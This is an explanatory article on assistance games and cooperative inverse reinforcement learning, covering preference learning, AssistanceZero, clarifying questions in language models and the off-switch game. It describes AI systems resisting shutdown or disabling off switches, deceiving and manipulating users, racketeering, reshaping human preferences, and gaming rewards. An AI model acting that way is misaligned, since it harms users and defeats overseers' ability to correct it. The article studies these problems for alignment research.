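# Assistance games and preferences that the machine can change

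## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. It has two players, the person and the assistant, which many papers call the human and the robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The assistant has to learn these preferences from what the person does while also being useful. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has since based a proposal for safe advanced AI on it.

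Russell and others expect an assistant of this kind to ask questions, accept correction and have less reason to mislead people, because people are its only source of information about its task. The standard model, however, assumes that the person's preferences never change. In practice they do, and an assistant that talks with someone every day may be one of the causes.

### Machines with a fixed objective

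Assistance games are an alternative to the usual way of designing AI systems, which Russell calls the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In the standard model, people define an objective and the machine chooses actions that it expects will achieve that objective. Other disciplines work the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise utility or profit.

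In reinforcement learning, where a machine improves by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A policy specifies an action for every situation the machine may meet. The same policy can turn out well or badly by chance, so designers compare policies by their expected reward, the average over all possible results, weighted by probability. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a run that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of this sum.

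Problems arise when the reward function is slightly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. Suppose each patch of dirt earns one point and γ is 0.99. A robot that cleans ten patches in ten steps and then stops collects about 9.6 points. A robot that endlessly sucks up and dumps the same patch earns a point every second step and collects about 50. The second robot is working correctly and follows a better policy for the reward function its designers wrote, but that function differs from the one they intended.

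The standard illustration of a misstated objective is the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish was clear and it was granted, so his food, drink and family turned to gold too. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) applies the story to badly thought-out prompts given to an advanced AI system. The damage a misstated wish can do depends on the power of whoever carries it out. A laboratory robot that can only roll along a corridor to the lift has few ways to go badly wrong. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to take steps in advance to secure it, including acquiring resources and resisting interference.

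### Learning the objective from people

If nobody can write the objective down correctly, a machine might instead infer it. The best-known method for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that a person's observed behaviour maximises. This reverses planning, which produces behaviour from a given reward function. IRL assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among them or a way of assigning probabilities to them.

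Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to two flaws in relying on IRL to watch people, infer their reward function and maximise it. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell added that such a robot would also wash its own face. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot the standing task of maximising reward for the person. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts alone and takes no account of the observer, but a person who knows that a machine is learning from them will behave differently. They will explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the machine make an undrinkable first cup. This is an inefficient way to make coffee, so an algorithm that assumes efficiency will misinterpret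 their behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind present-day chatbots, also learns from people. Raters compare two or more of a language model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. Usually, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. RLHF thus replaces a hand-written objective with a learned one, but the last step still treats the learned score as a fixed objective, and an answer that merely looks good to raters scores as high as one that is good. According to Wiblin's (2026) summary in *One of AI’s most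 careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, now holds that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

### Three principles and a definition

Russell set out his alternative for a general audience in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). He gave three principles, which he addressed to the people who design machines and did not intend as lines of code:

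1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever the machine learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from their behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers everything that a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" covers any choice between options.

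The formal model came three years before the book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a list of components, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where H stands for the human and R, as a superscript, for the robot:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant. The two sets can differ.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state s′, given the present state s and the action of each player.
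- Θ is the set of possible values of the preference parameter θ, the unknown quantity that fixes which reward function the person has. The paper describes these values as "static reward parameters, only observed by H".
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the common prior, that is, the probabilities that both players give to each starting state and each value of θ before play begins.
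- γ is the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. Both receive the reward, but only the person can observe it, as Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan. If the assistant could observe the reward, it could often work out θ directly.

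In an example from the 2016 paper, a person needs paperclips and staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where the parameter θ lies between 0 and 1. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely under the prior. If the assistant had to act before seeing the person's move, it would use the average θ of 0.5. Ninety of either item would be worth 45 in expectation and fifty of each would be worth 50, so it should make fifty of each. But if the person first makes two paperclips, and the assistant assumes that the person is acting as though alone, it concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. Ninety paperclips are now worth 67.5 in expectation, so the assistant should make those instead.

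The switch illustrates a point Russell considers central. If a machine can never learn more about an uncertain objective, the uncertainty makes no difference to its behaviour, because it can replace the objective with its average and proceed as in the standard model. This replacement is no longer valid once more evidence may arrive. His model therefore differs from the standard one because information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running.

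The same example shows why the person has a reason to teach. If θ is 0.52, the person very slightly prefers paperclips. A person who ignores the assistant makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant then makes ninety more, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, and the assistant takes this to mean near-indifference, the total is 1 + 50 = 51. The person gives up 0.04 in the first move and gains 3.2 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour that is optimal in isolation need not be part of the best joint plan.

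The assistant therefore cannot interpret an action without some model of the person's policy. Two paperclips imply that θ is above 0.5 if the person is acting alone, but above roughly 0.55 if the person is teaching in the best way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games. In the paper's running example, a person and a robot stack blocks towards one of two target shapes. As in the 2016 formulation, the person knows the goal and the robot starts with only a belief about it.

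### What the definition assumes about θ

In this definition, only the person observes θ, which gives the assistant a reason to watch and the person a reason to teach. The definition therefore assumes that people know their own preferences completely. It also treats θ as static, drawn at random once before the first move. The transition rule T describes how actions change the state of the world, but the definition has no rule for how they might change θ.

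The static clause makes the mathematics much easier. The person's initial look at θ is the only private information in the game, so the assistant can store everything it needs to remember about the person as a belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief. They also show that finding such a pair reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states multiplied by the number of values of θ. General algorithms for two cooperating players with private information need computation that grows doubly exponentially. The reduced problem can still be very hard, and the result applies to two players who coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ,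 which actual users and products can't be expected to do.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is the simplest base case of an assistance game. He said the game people actually face involves many people, a great deal of missing information and "non-stationary rewards", meaning preferences that change.

### Origins, and Russell's present view

Researchers treated help as a decision problem with a hidden goal before CIRL. In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, modelled an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal it cannot see and picks helpful actions to lower the overall cost. Their intended uses included organising tasks for office workers and helping people with dementia. In a longer 2014 article with the same title, Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a certain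 result. No efficient general solution is known for problems in this class. Their models treat the person as part of the environment, whereas CIRL makes the person a player, which allows for teaching. Assistance games also resemble the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer looks for incentives that lead an employee to serve the employer's interests. However, the assistant has no interests of its own in the model, so any conflict comes only from what it does not know.

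Later work relaxed several of the original assumptions, with versions for people who make mistakes, people who do not know their own preferences, and groups. "Assistance game" became the name for the whole family. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool. He said that building a system at that time as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives were too weak.

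Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, a week after OpenAI scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his reasoning. Russell regrets having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014 because he thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he calls unattainable. He also rejects the idea that alignment is a one-time procedure after which people can leave a system to run by itself. The headlines overstate his retreat, since the second of his principles already assumes that the machine does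 not have the full objective. He does not rely on design alone, and wants governments to certify AI models before they reach the market, as they do passenger aircraft.

### The promise and the gap

The most compact statement of what the framework can and cannot do is in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of ways AI could harm whole societies. *TASRA* names three dangers that can arise when one person delegates to one AI system: deception, racketeering and self-preservation. Deception can arise when the system's learning objective consists entirely of user feedback, because the system may score highly partly by tricking the user into thinking it more helpful than it is. Racketeering can arise when the objective rises with user engagement. The system then creates new problems that make the user rely on it more, for instance by debilitating the user or raising what other people expect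 of them. The term recalls protection rackets, whose operators charge to remove a danger they cause. In one of the paper's fictional stories, a company's automated testing system finds that it can win more users by leading existing ones to create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Self-preservation is an incentive to stop the user from turning the system off, which the system could try to do through deception or racketeering.

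Critch and Russell write that assistance games help "to some degree" with deception, racketeering and self-preservation. An assistant that deceives the person corrupts its own information about what it is supposed to achieve, so it does worse by its own objective. Racketeering and self-preservation at the person's expense are also poor strategies because they lower the reward that the two players share. Critch and Russell give this argument in a few sentences and without a proof, though a separate model, the off-switch game, analyzes shutdown in detail. They add that the assistant can still malfunction if its designers get the parameters of the game wrong.

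They then point out that assistance games in their simplest form do not address the possibility that the technology itself changes the user's preferences. Some users might welcome a change in their core values, while others would be horrified. The issue is hard to avoid because people use AI largely as a source of information. Russell lists it among the open problems of his approach, and asks how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

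The office-supplies game shows how such an incentive could arise. If a person values paperclips and staples equally, the assistant's best option is fifty of each, worth 50. If it could first persuade that person to care only about paperclips, its ninety paperclips would be worth 90 by the person's new preferences. The 2016 definition rules out such persuasion by holding θ constant, so no proof that relies on this definition can show that an assistant able to change a person's preferences would refrain from doing so.

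## How does the assistant learn what the person wants, and how well has this worked?

An assistant in an assistance game updates its belief about θ each time the person acts. As long as θ stays the same, evidence from these actions accumulates. The calculation takes only a few lines in a small example, but it has been hard to do in larger ones. Until 2025, researchers worked almost entirely with toy problems.

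### Updating a belief

Suppose a person likes either tea or coffee, and the assistant gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The drink the person likes has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. People sometimes pick the wrong option through haste or inattention. In a common model of such errors, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where a higher β means that the person picks the better option more reliably. A person who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. With β = 1, someone who likes tea chooses it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and someone who likes coffee chooses tea with probability of about 0.27.

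When the assistant sees the person choose tea, it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each preference by the probability of that choice under that preference, then rescales so that the beliefs sum to 1. A tea lover is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to choose tea as a coffee lover is, so the odds move from 1:1 to 2.72:1, and the assistant's belief that the person prefers tea rises to 0.73. A second cup of tea brings the odds to 7.39:1 and the belief to 0.88, and a third brings them to about 20:1 and 0.95. If the assistant had assumed β = 3, a single cup would have raised the belief to 0.95, so the designer's assumption about how reliably people choose determines how much the assistant concludes from each action.

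Now the assistant has to serve one drink, and it can first ask the person which one they want. The person answers truthfully, but asking reduces the assistant's reward by 0.1. If it serves without asking, its expected reward equals the probability it assigns to the more likely drink. If it asks, it is sure to serve the right drink and receives 0.9. So it should ask unless that probability is above 0.9.

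| Cups of tea observed | Belief in tea | Value of serving now | Value of asking first | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | ask |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | ask |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | ask |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | serve tea |

The threshold depends on how often the assistant will use the answer. If it will serve this person on ten mornings and learn nothing more along the way, then even at a belief of 0.95 it expects to serve 0.5 wrong cups in total. Asking a question that lowers the payoff by 0.1 is therefore worthwhile, provided that the answer is still true on the tenth morning.

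### A single decision-maker with a hidden state

If the person's choices follow a known rule, as in the tea example, the assistant can treat the person as part of its surroundings, with one feature it cannot see. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts in a world whose state is partly hidden. The agent receives observations that give information about the hidden part, and its plans can depend on what it will observe, such as "ask, then serve whatever the person names". Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding the assistant's best response to any fixed human policy is a POMDP, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues recount in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

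A person who adapts to the assistant has no fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled this case by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule that assigns the person an action for every possible θ. The tea example has four such rules: take the drink you like, take the other one, always take tea, and always take coffee. The coordinator sees everything that both players can see but doesn't know θ, so the two-player game becomes a POMDP with θ as its hidden part.

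This reduction keeps the number of hidden states small but makes the number of options very large. If the person has |Aᴴ| actions and there are |Θ| possible preferences, the coordinator must consider |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| rules. Five actions and ten preferences give 9,765,625 rules at every step, and the coordinator can combine each one with any of the assistant's actions. General POMDP algorithms perform poorly with so many options, so for two years the reduction was mainly of theoretical use.

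### Why people teach

In the office-supplies game, the person gained by giving up a little reward on the first move so that the assistant could choose better on the second. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on a larger problem, an apprenticeship experiment on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half, a simulated person steered a robot while the robot inferred the reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. The researchers compared expert demonstrations, which collect as much reward as possible along the way, with instructive demonstrations, which give up some of that reward to pass through the kinds of places that a person with these preferences would visit on average.

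In one illustrated example, the expert went directly to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the grid was much more accurate. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, with either three or ten features describing each location, instructive demonstrations led to better results on every measure, including regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true preferences.

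A follow-up test varied how reliable the robot expected the person to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same perfect path. Neither test used human volunteers, so the results show what people would gain by teaching but not whether they do teach.

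An assistant that assumes the person is acting alone can also fail to learn what the person is trying to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with its block-stacking task. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the person wants shape A or shape B. For A, the next block must go at the side. B needs a block at the side and another on top, in either order. The assistant assumes that a person who wants A always goes to the side, while a person who wants B does so half the time. If its initial belief in A is b, a block at the side raises that belief to 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the assistant puts its own block on top and completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A has no move that prevents this. Assuming that the person is more careful doesn't help, because a block at the side is an optimal move for both shapes. An assistant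 that expects teaching would infer A from a block at the side, because someone who wanted B would have put a block on top, where only B needs one.

### Planning thousands of times faster

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid listing all the person's rules, using the fact that the person knows θ. Each possible plan for the assistant specifies how it would respond to each of the person's actions. When evaluating a plan, the planner can therefore calculate which action would serve the person best for each θ, and drop the others.

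The calculation runs backwards from the end of the game. Let σ be a plan in which the assistant takes action aᴿ now and, after seeing the person do aᴴ, continues with the plan v(aᴴ). If s stands for the state of the world together with θ, the value of the plan is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ_s′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′).

This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the person takes the action with the best continuation. The planner only has to choose among the assistant's actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds an optimal policy. The time and memory needed for each step fall by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|. The method also doesn't require people to choose perfectly. Replacing the maximum with an average weighted by the Boltzmann rule gives the best plan for working with a person who makes mistakes.

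In a test of the new method on a cooking task, the person wants one of several dishes and both players add one ingredient at a time. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved even the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. A version of the new method that estimates values by sampling handled a game with about ten billion states.

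Solving these games showed how the best pairs of players behave. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich (two slices of bread and one portion of meat) or tomato soup (one slice of bread, one portion of meat and two of tomatoes). The assistant starts with meat, which both dishes need. The person then adds tomatoes if they want soup, or does nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich. A cook working alone would gain nothing by waiting, but here adding bread would leave the assistant unsure, since both dishes need it. If the person waits, the assistant can infer that they want a sandwich, because it expects a person who wants soup to add tomatoes. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish, while pairs in which the simulated person acted as though alone failed up to half the time.

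Teaching also made the pair more tolerant of mistakes. In a game with four recipes, a simulated person who taught got the right dish more than 90% of the time, even with Boltzmann-style errors. A simulated person who acted as though alone got it about 70% of the time when choosing perfectly and about 40% when making errors. In a small pilot with real people, Malik and colleagues found some signs that people teach a robot partner this way, but called the evidence very preliminary.

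### Learning and acting at the same time

Most methods for learning from people, including RLHF, first learn a reward function and then find actions that score well. Shah and colleagues compared this approach with an assistant that uses a single policy for learning and acting, and described several behaviours that appear only when the two are combined.

In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for a person who is busy elsewhere. It doesn't know whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Every pie needs the same dough, so the robot makes the dough first and asks about the filling once the person is available. If time is running out and the person has not come back, it guesses. In another version, the robot knows that the person wants apple pie, but there is a 20% chance that some of the apples have worms, and it doesn't know whether wormy apples belong in the compost or the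 rubbish. The best policy is to ask only if worms turn up. A system that has to finish learning before it starts to act must either ask every such question in advance or do without the answers. The assistant can also learn from things the person does in the shared kitchen for their own purposes rather than to give feedback.

A two-stage system that went back to people for more feedback would recover some of these advantages. But it would have reason to keep its options open by making the dough first only if it planned for that feedback. In that case, it would be solving an assistance problem. The examples are small enough for standard algorithms, and Shah and colleagues offered them as illustrations of behaviour, not as a practical method.

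### AssistanceZero

Assistance games in the literature before 2025 had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their game, based on the block-building video game Minecraft, a person wants to build a particular house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 20,000 actions, although only some are possible at any moment. The goals are houses that people had designed for an earlier research project. Both players gain one point for an action that brings the building closer to the goal and lose one point for an action that takes it further away.

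The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly based on the rewards it receives. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and some reasonable guesses also lost points, so the rewards mainly discouraged building and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The best variant, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a bonus for correct blocks, built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from working.

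Their own algorithm separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, and it needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game both of these depend on θ. AssistanceZero fills the gap with a neural network that has four outputs:

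- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of the goal, given as the probability of each block type at each position;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

During the search, the program samples the person's next actions from the predictions and scores each step by its average reward over the predicted goals. In training, the goal predictor learns from the true plans of the simulated houses, so it doesn't have to infer them from noisy rewards. Working with a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search turned off after training, so the improvement over PPO doesn't come from extra computation when it acts.

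To train such an assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person who behaves like a real one, so they compared eight models with recordings of five people. Models that choose nearly optimal actions predicted people badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. One of these models approximates Boltzmann rationality, the error model in the tea example, which is convenient for calculation. Models that imitate recorded actions predicted people well but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with these models also did best with the other simulated people, and assistants trained with the near-optimal models did worst.

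Laidlaw and colleagues then compared assistance games with the methods behind existing AI products. One alternative learned to predict the builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. Another started from that model and learned to imitate a human expert helping someone build, as in the supervised stage of training a chatbot. The researchers also recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. Participants did not know which assistant they were working with.

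| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Participants' rating of helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates a human expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong blocks by itself.

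The experiment provides good evidence that an assistance game with a huge number of goals is solvable and that the resulting assistant helps real people. It provides weaker evidence that the approach works better than the alternatives. The imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, besides its earlier training on simulated building. The experiment did not test full RLHF, because raters would have had to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The task also suits the theory. Participants could see their house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and the blueprint never changed.

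### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way but left this to future work. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a written description of a task would take the place of θ. One language model would act as the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expected this to reward clarifying questions and weaken the incentive to deceive.

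Until then, assistance games had had little effect on how developers train large models. Lawrence Chan's *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) looks back on a 2019 study of people who are still discovering their own preferences. In that version, the assistant must track both θ and the person's beliefs about it, which makes the calculation much harder. Chan writes that models of this type "never really saw much traction" because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. RLHF became the default instead. It has no person acting alongside the AI system and does not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about what they want.

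Several recent projects come close to the proposed setup. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model learns from whole conversations with a simulated user. The judges who score the conversations see the user's underlying intent, but the assistant does not. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) pairs an assistant with a simulated user who knows the intended meaning of an ambiguous query. The assistant can ask which meaning is intended or give an answer that covers several. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) hides details of a request and rewards the assistant according to the share of those details that its final output gets right. One version of the training has the assistant ask one question per hidden detail, so it learns what to ask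 but not whether to ask.

All three rely on simulated users, and an assistant can learn the wrong behavior from a simulated user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a case in which researchers rewarded an assistant for reducing its uncertainty. The simulated user was so cooperative that it answered any vague question with the next piece of hidden information. The assistant soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the user would like to add anything else. In terms of the theory, this was the best response to a bad model of a person. It earned high rewards in training but did not work when the task called for precise questions. The researchers solved the problem by training with a stricter simulated user.

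The most direct application so far involves no training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" and presents REVOIR, a method for playing it with an existing language model. Earlier algorithms cannot handle free-text intents, so REVOIR uses approximations. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the scores and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. As in the tea example, it asks only if this gain outweighs the downside of asking.

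The rule differs from the common approach of asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most. Asking where the tea drinker grew up might be very informative without changing which drink the assistant should serve. On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked.

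Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also looked at users who can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the tea drinker can send back a wrong cup, with a penalty of 0.15. With a belief of 0.5, a guess has an average penalty of 0.075, less than the 0.1 for a question, so the assistant should serve a cup without asking. In a question-answering test, REVOIR likewise often answered before asking. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt well, and they asked fewer questions the more reasoning effort they used. The users in these tests were again language models, although the assistant's internal model of the user differed from the simulator it talked to.

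This work covers one part of an assistance game, finding out what a user means by a request. The user's intent is fixed before the conversation starts and lasts only until the task is done.

### What efficient learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero and REVOIR are limited by their models of the user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be guaranteed without such a model, when two players must develop an understanding from scratch. The game lasts T rounds. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant also observes the reward, which the 2016 definition did not allow. θ can change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence it.

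The players' reward is compared with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where one policy sets the person's action for each θ and the other sets the assistant's response to each action. Checking every pair is impractical, since ten preferences and five actions for each player give about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that efficient learning can still guarantee a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. If the best pair earns 0.8 a round, the players' average reward is guaranteed to approach at least about 0.51.

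The proof treats the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs an action by the person with the assistant's response to it, and each action appears only once. In every round, the person picks the item that best suits the current θ. Adding an item to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one, because the existing items already serve many preferences fairly well. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and good approximate methods exist for problems that have it.

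These methods first find a blend of menus, which is easy, and then turn the blend into a single menu by a random draw. The factor 1 − 1/e reflects how much value the draw can lose. Suppose n items would each suit a certain preference, and each has a weight of 1/n in the blend. If the draws are independent, the final menu includes at least one of these items with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This probability is 0.75 for two items and falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

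The two players must also coordinate without a central planner. The person privately runs the joint calculation and plays their own half of the result, while the assistant tries out responses and learns which ones work well after each of the person's actions. This succeeds if the person changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The total shortfall then grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person spell out a new policy through a series of actions, halving it takes only about four times as many.

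Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, algorithms that use random choices could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe they can't. The limit comes from the difficulty of the computation rather than from missing information, since it remains even if a single planner controls both players. It applies to the hardest games, and some games can be much easier. In the class of games that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies, a single well-chosen action reveals the goal and the best joint policy is quick to compute.

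The 63% guarantee depends on the person following a prescribed learning algorithm, which real users will do only loosely if at all. It also depends on the sequence of preferences being fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning once preferences can react to what happens in the game.

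## Why would uncertainty make an assistant accept correction?

Russell expects machines to resist shutdown because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that this reason disappears if the machine is unsure what the person wants and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about that. Such a machine would be corrigible, meaning that people could correct it or shut it down without resistance. The argument uses a very small assistance game. It is valid under the game's assumptions, and most later work examines what happens when one of them fails.

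### The off-switch game

The assistant has a single plan, whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, disabling the off switch or otherwise bypassing the person. Both players then receive U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait, which means announcing the plan and letting the person decide. Both players receive U if the person allows the plan and 0 if the person switches the assistant off.

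A person who chooses well allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), which has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. An assistant that decides alone has to choose between acting and shutting down based on the average of U, so it can expect only max(E[U], 0). This can't be more than the value of waiting. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0.

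Suppose the assistant thinks U is equally likely to be −4, 1 or 6. Acting is worth (−4 + 1 + 6)/3 = 1, and shutdown is worth 0. Waiting is worth (0 + 1 + 6)/3, or about 2.33. The extra 1.33 comes entirely from the case where the plan is harmful and the person stops it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant facing a rational person is strictly better off waiting whenever it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. Even an assistant 99% sure its plan is good should wait. The reasoning is the same as for any free information, which can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

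The result requires the person's choice to depend on U. If the switch instead cut the power at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 in the example, and the assistant would do better to act.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the plan is worth. The person lets the harmful plan go ahead with probability e and allows each of the good ones with probability 1 − e. Waiting is then worth

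(−4e + (1 − e) + 6(1 − e))/3 = (7 − 11e)/3.

With an error rate of 10%, this value is still 1.97. Once the error rate passes 4/11, or about 36%, the value falls below 1 and the assistant does better by acting without permission.

The break-even point depends on how much doubt the assistant has. The table below varies the probability of a harmful plan and splits the remaining probability equally between 1 and 6.

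| Probability that U = −4 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Advantage of waiting | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 36% |
| 10% | 2.75 | 3.15 | 0.40 | 11% |
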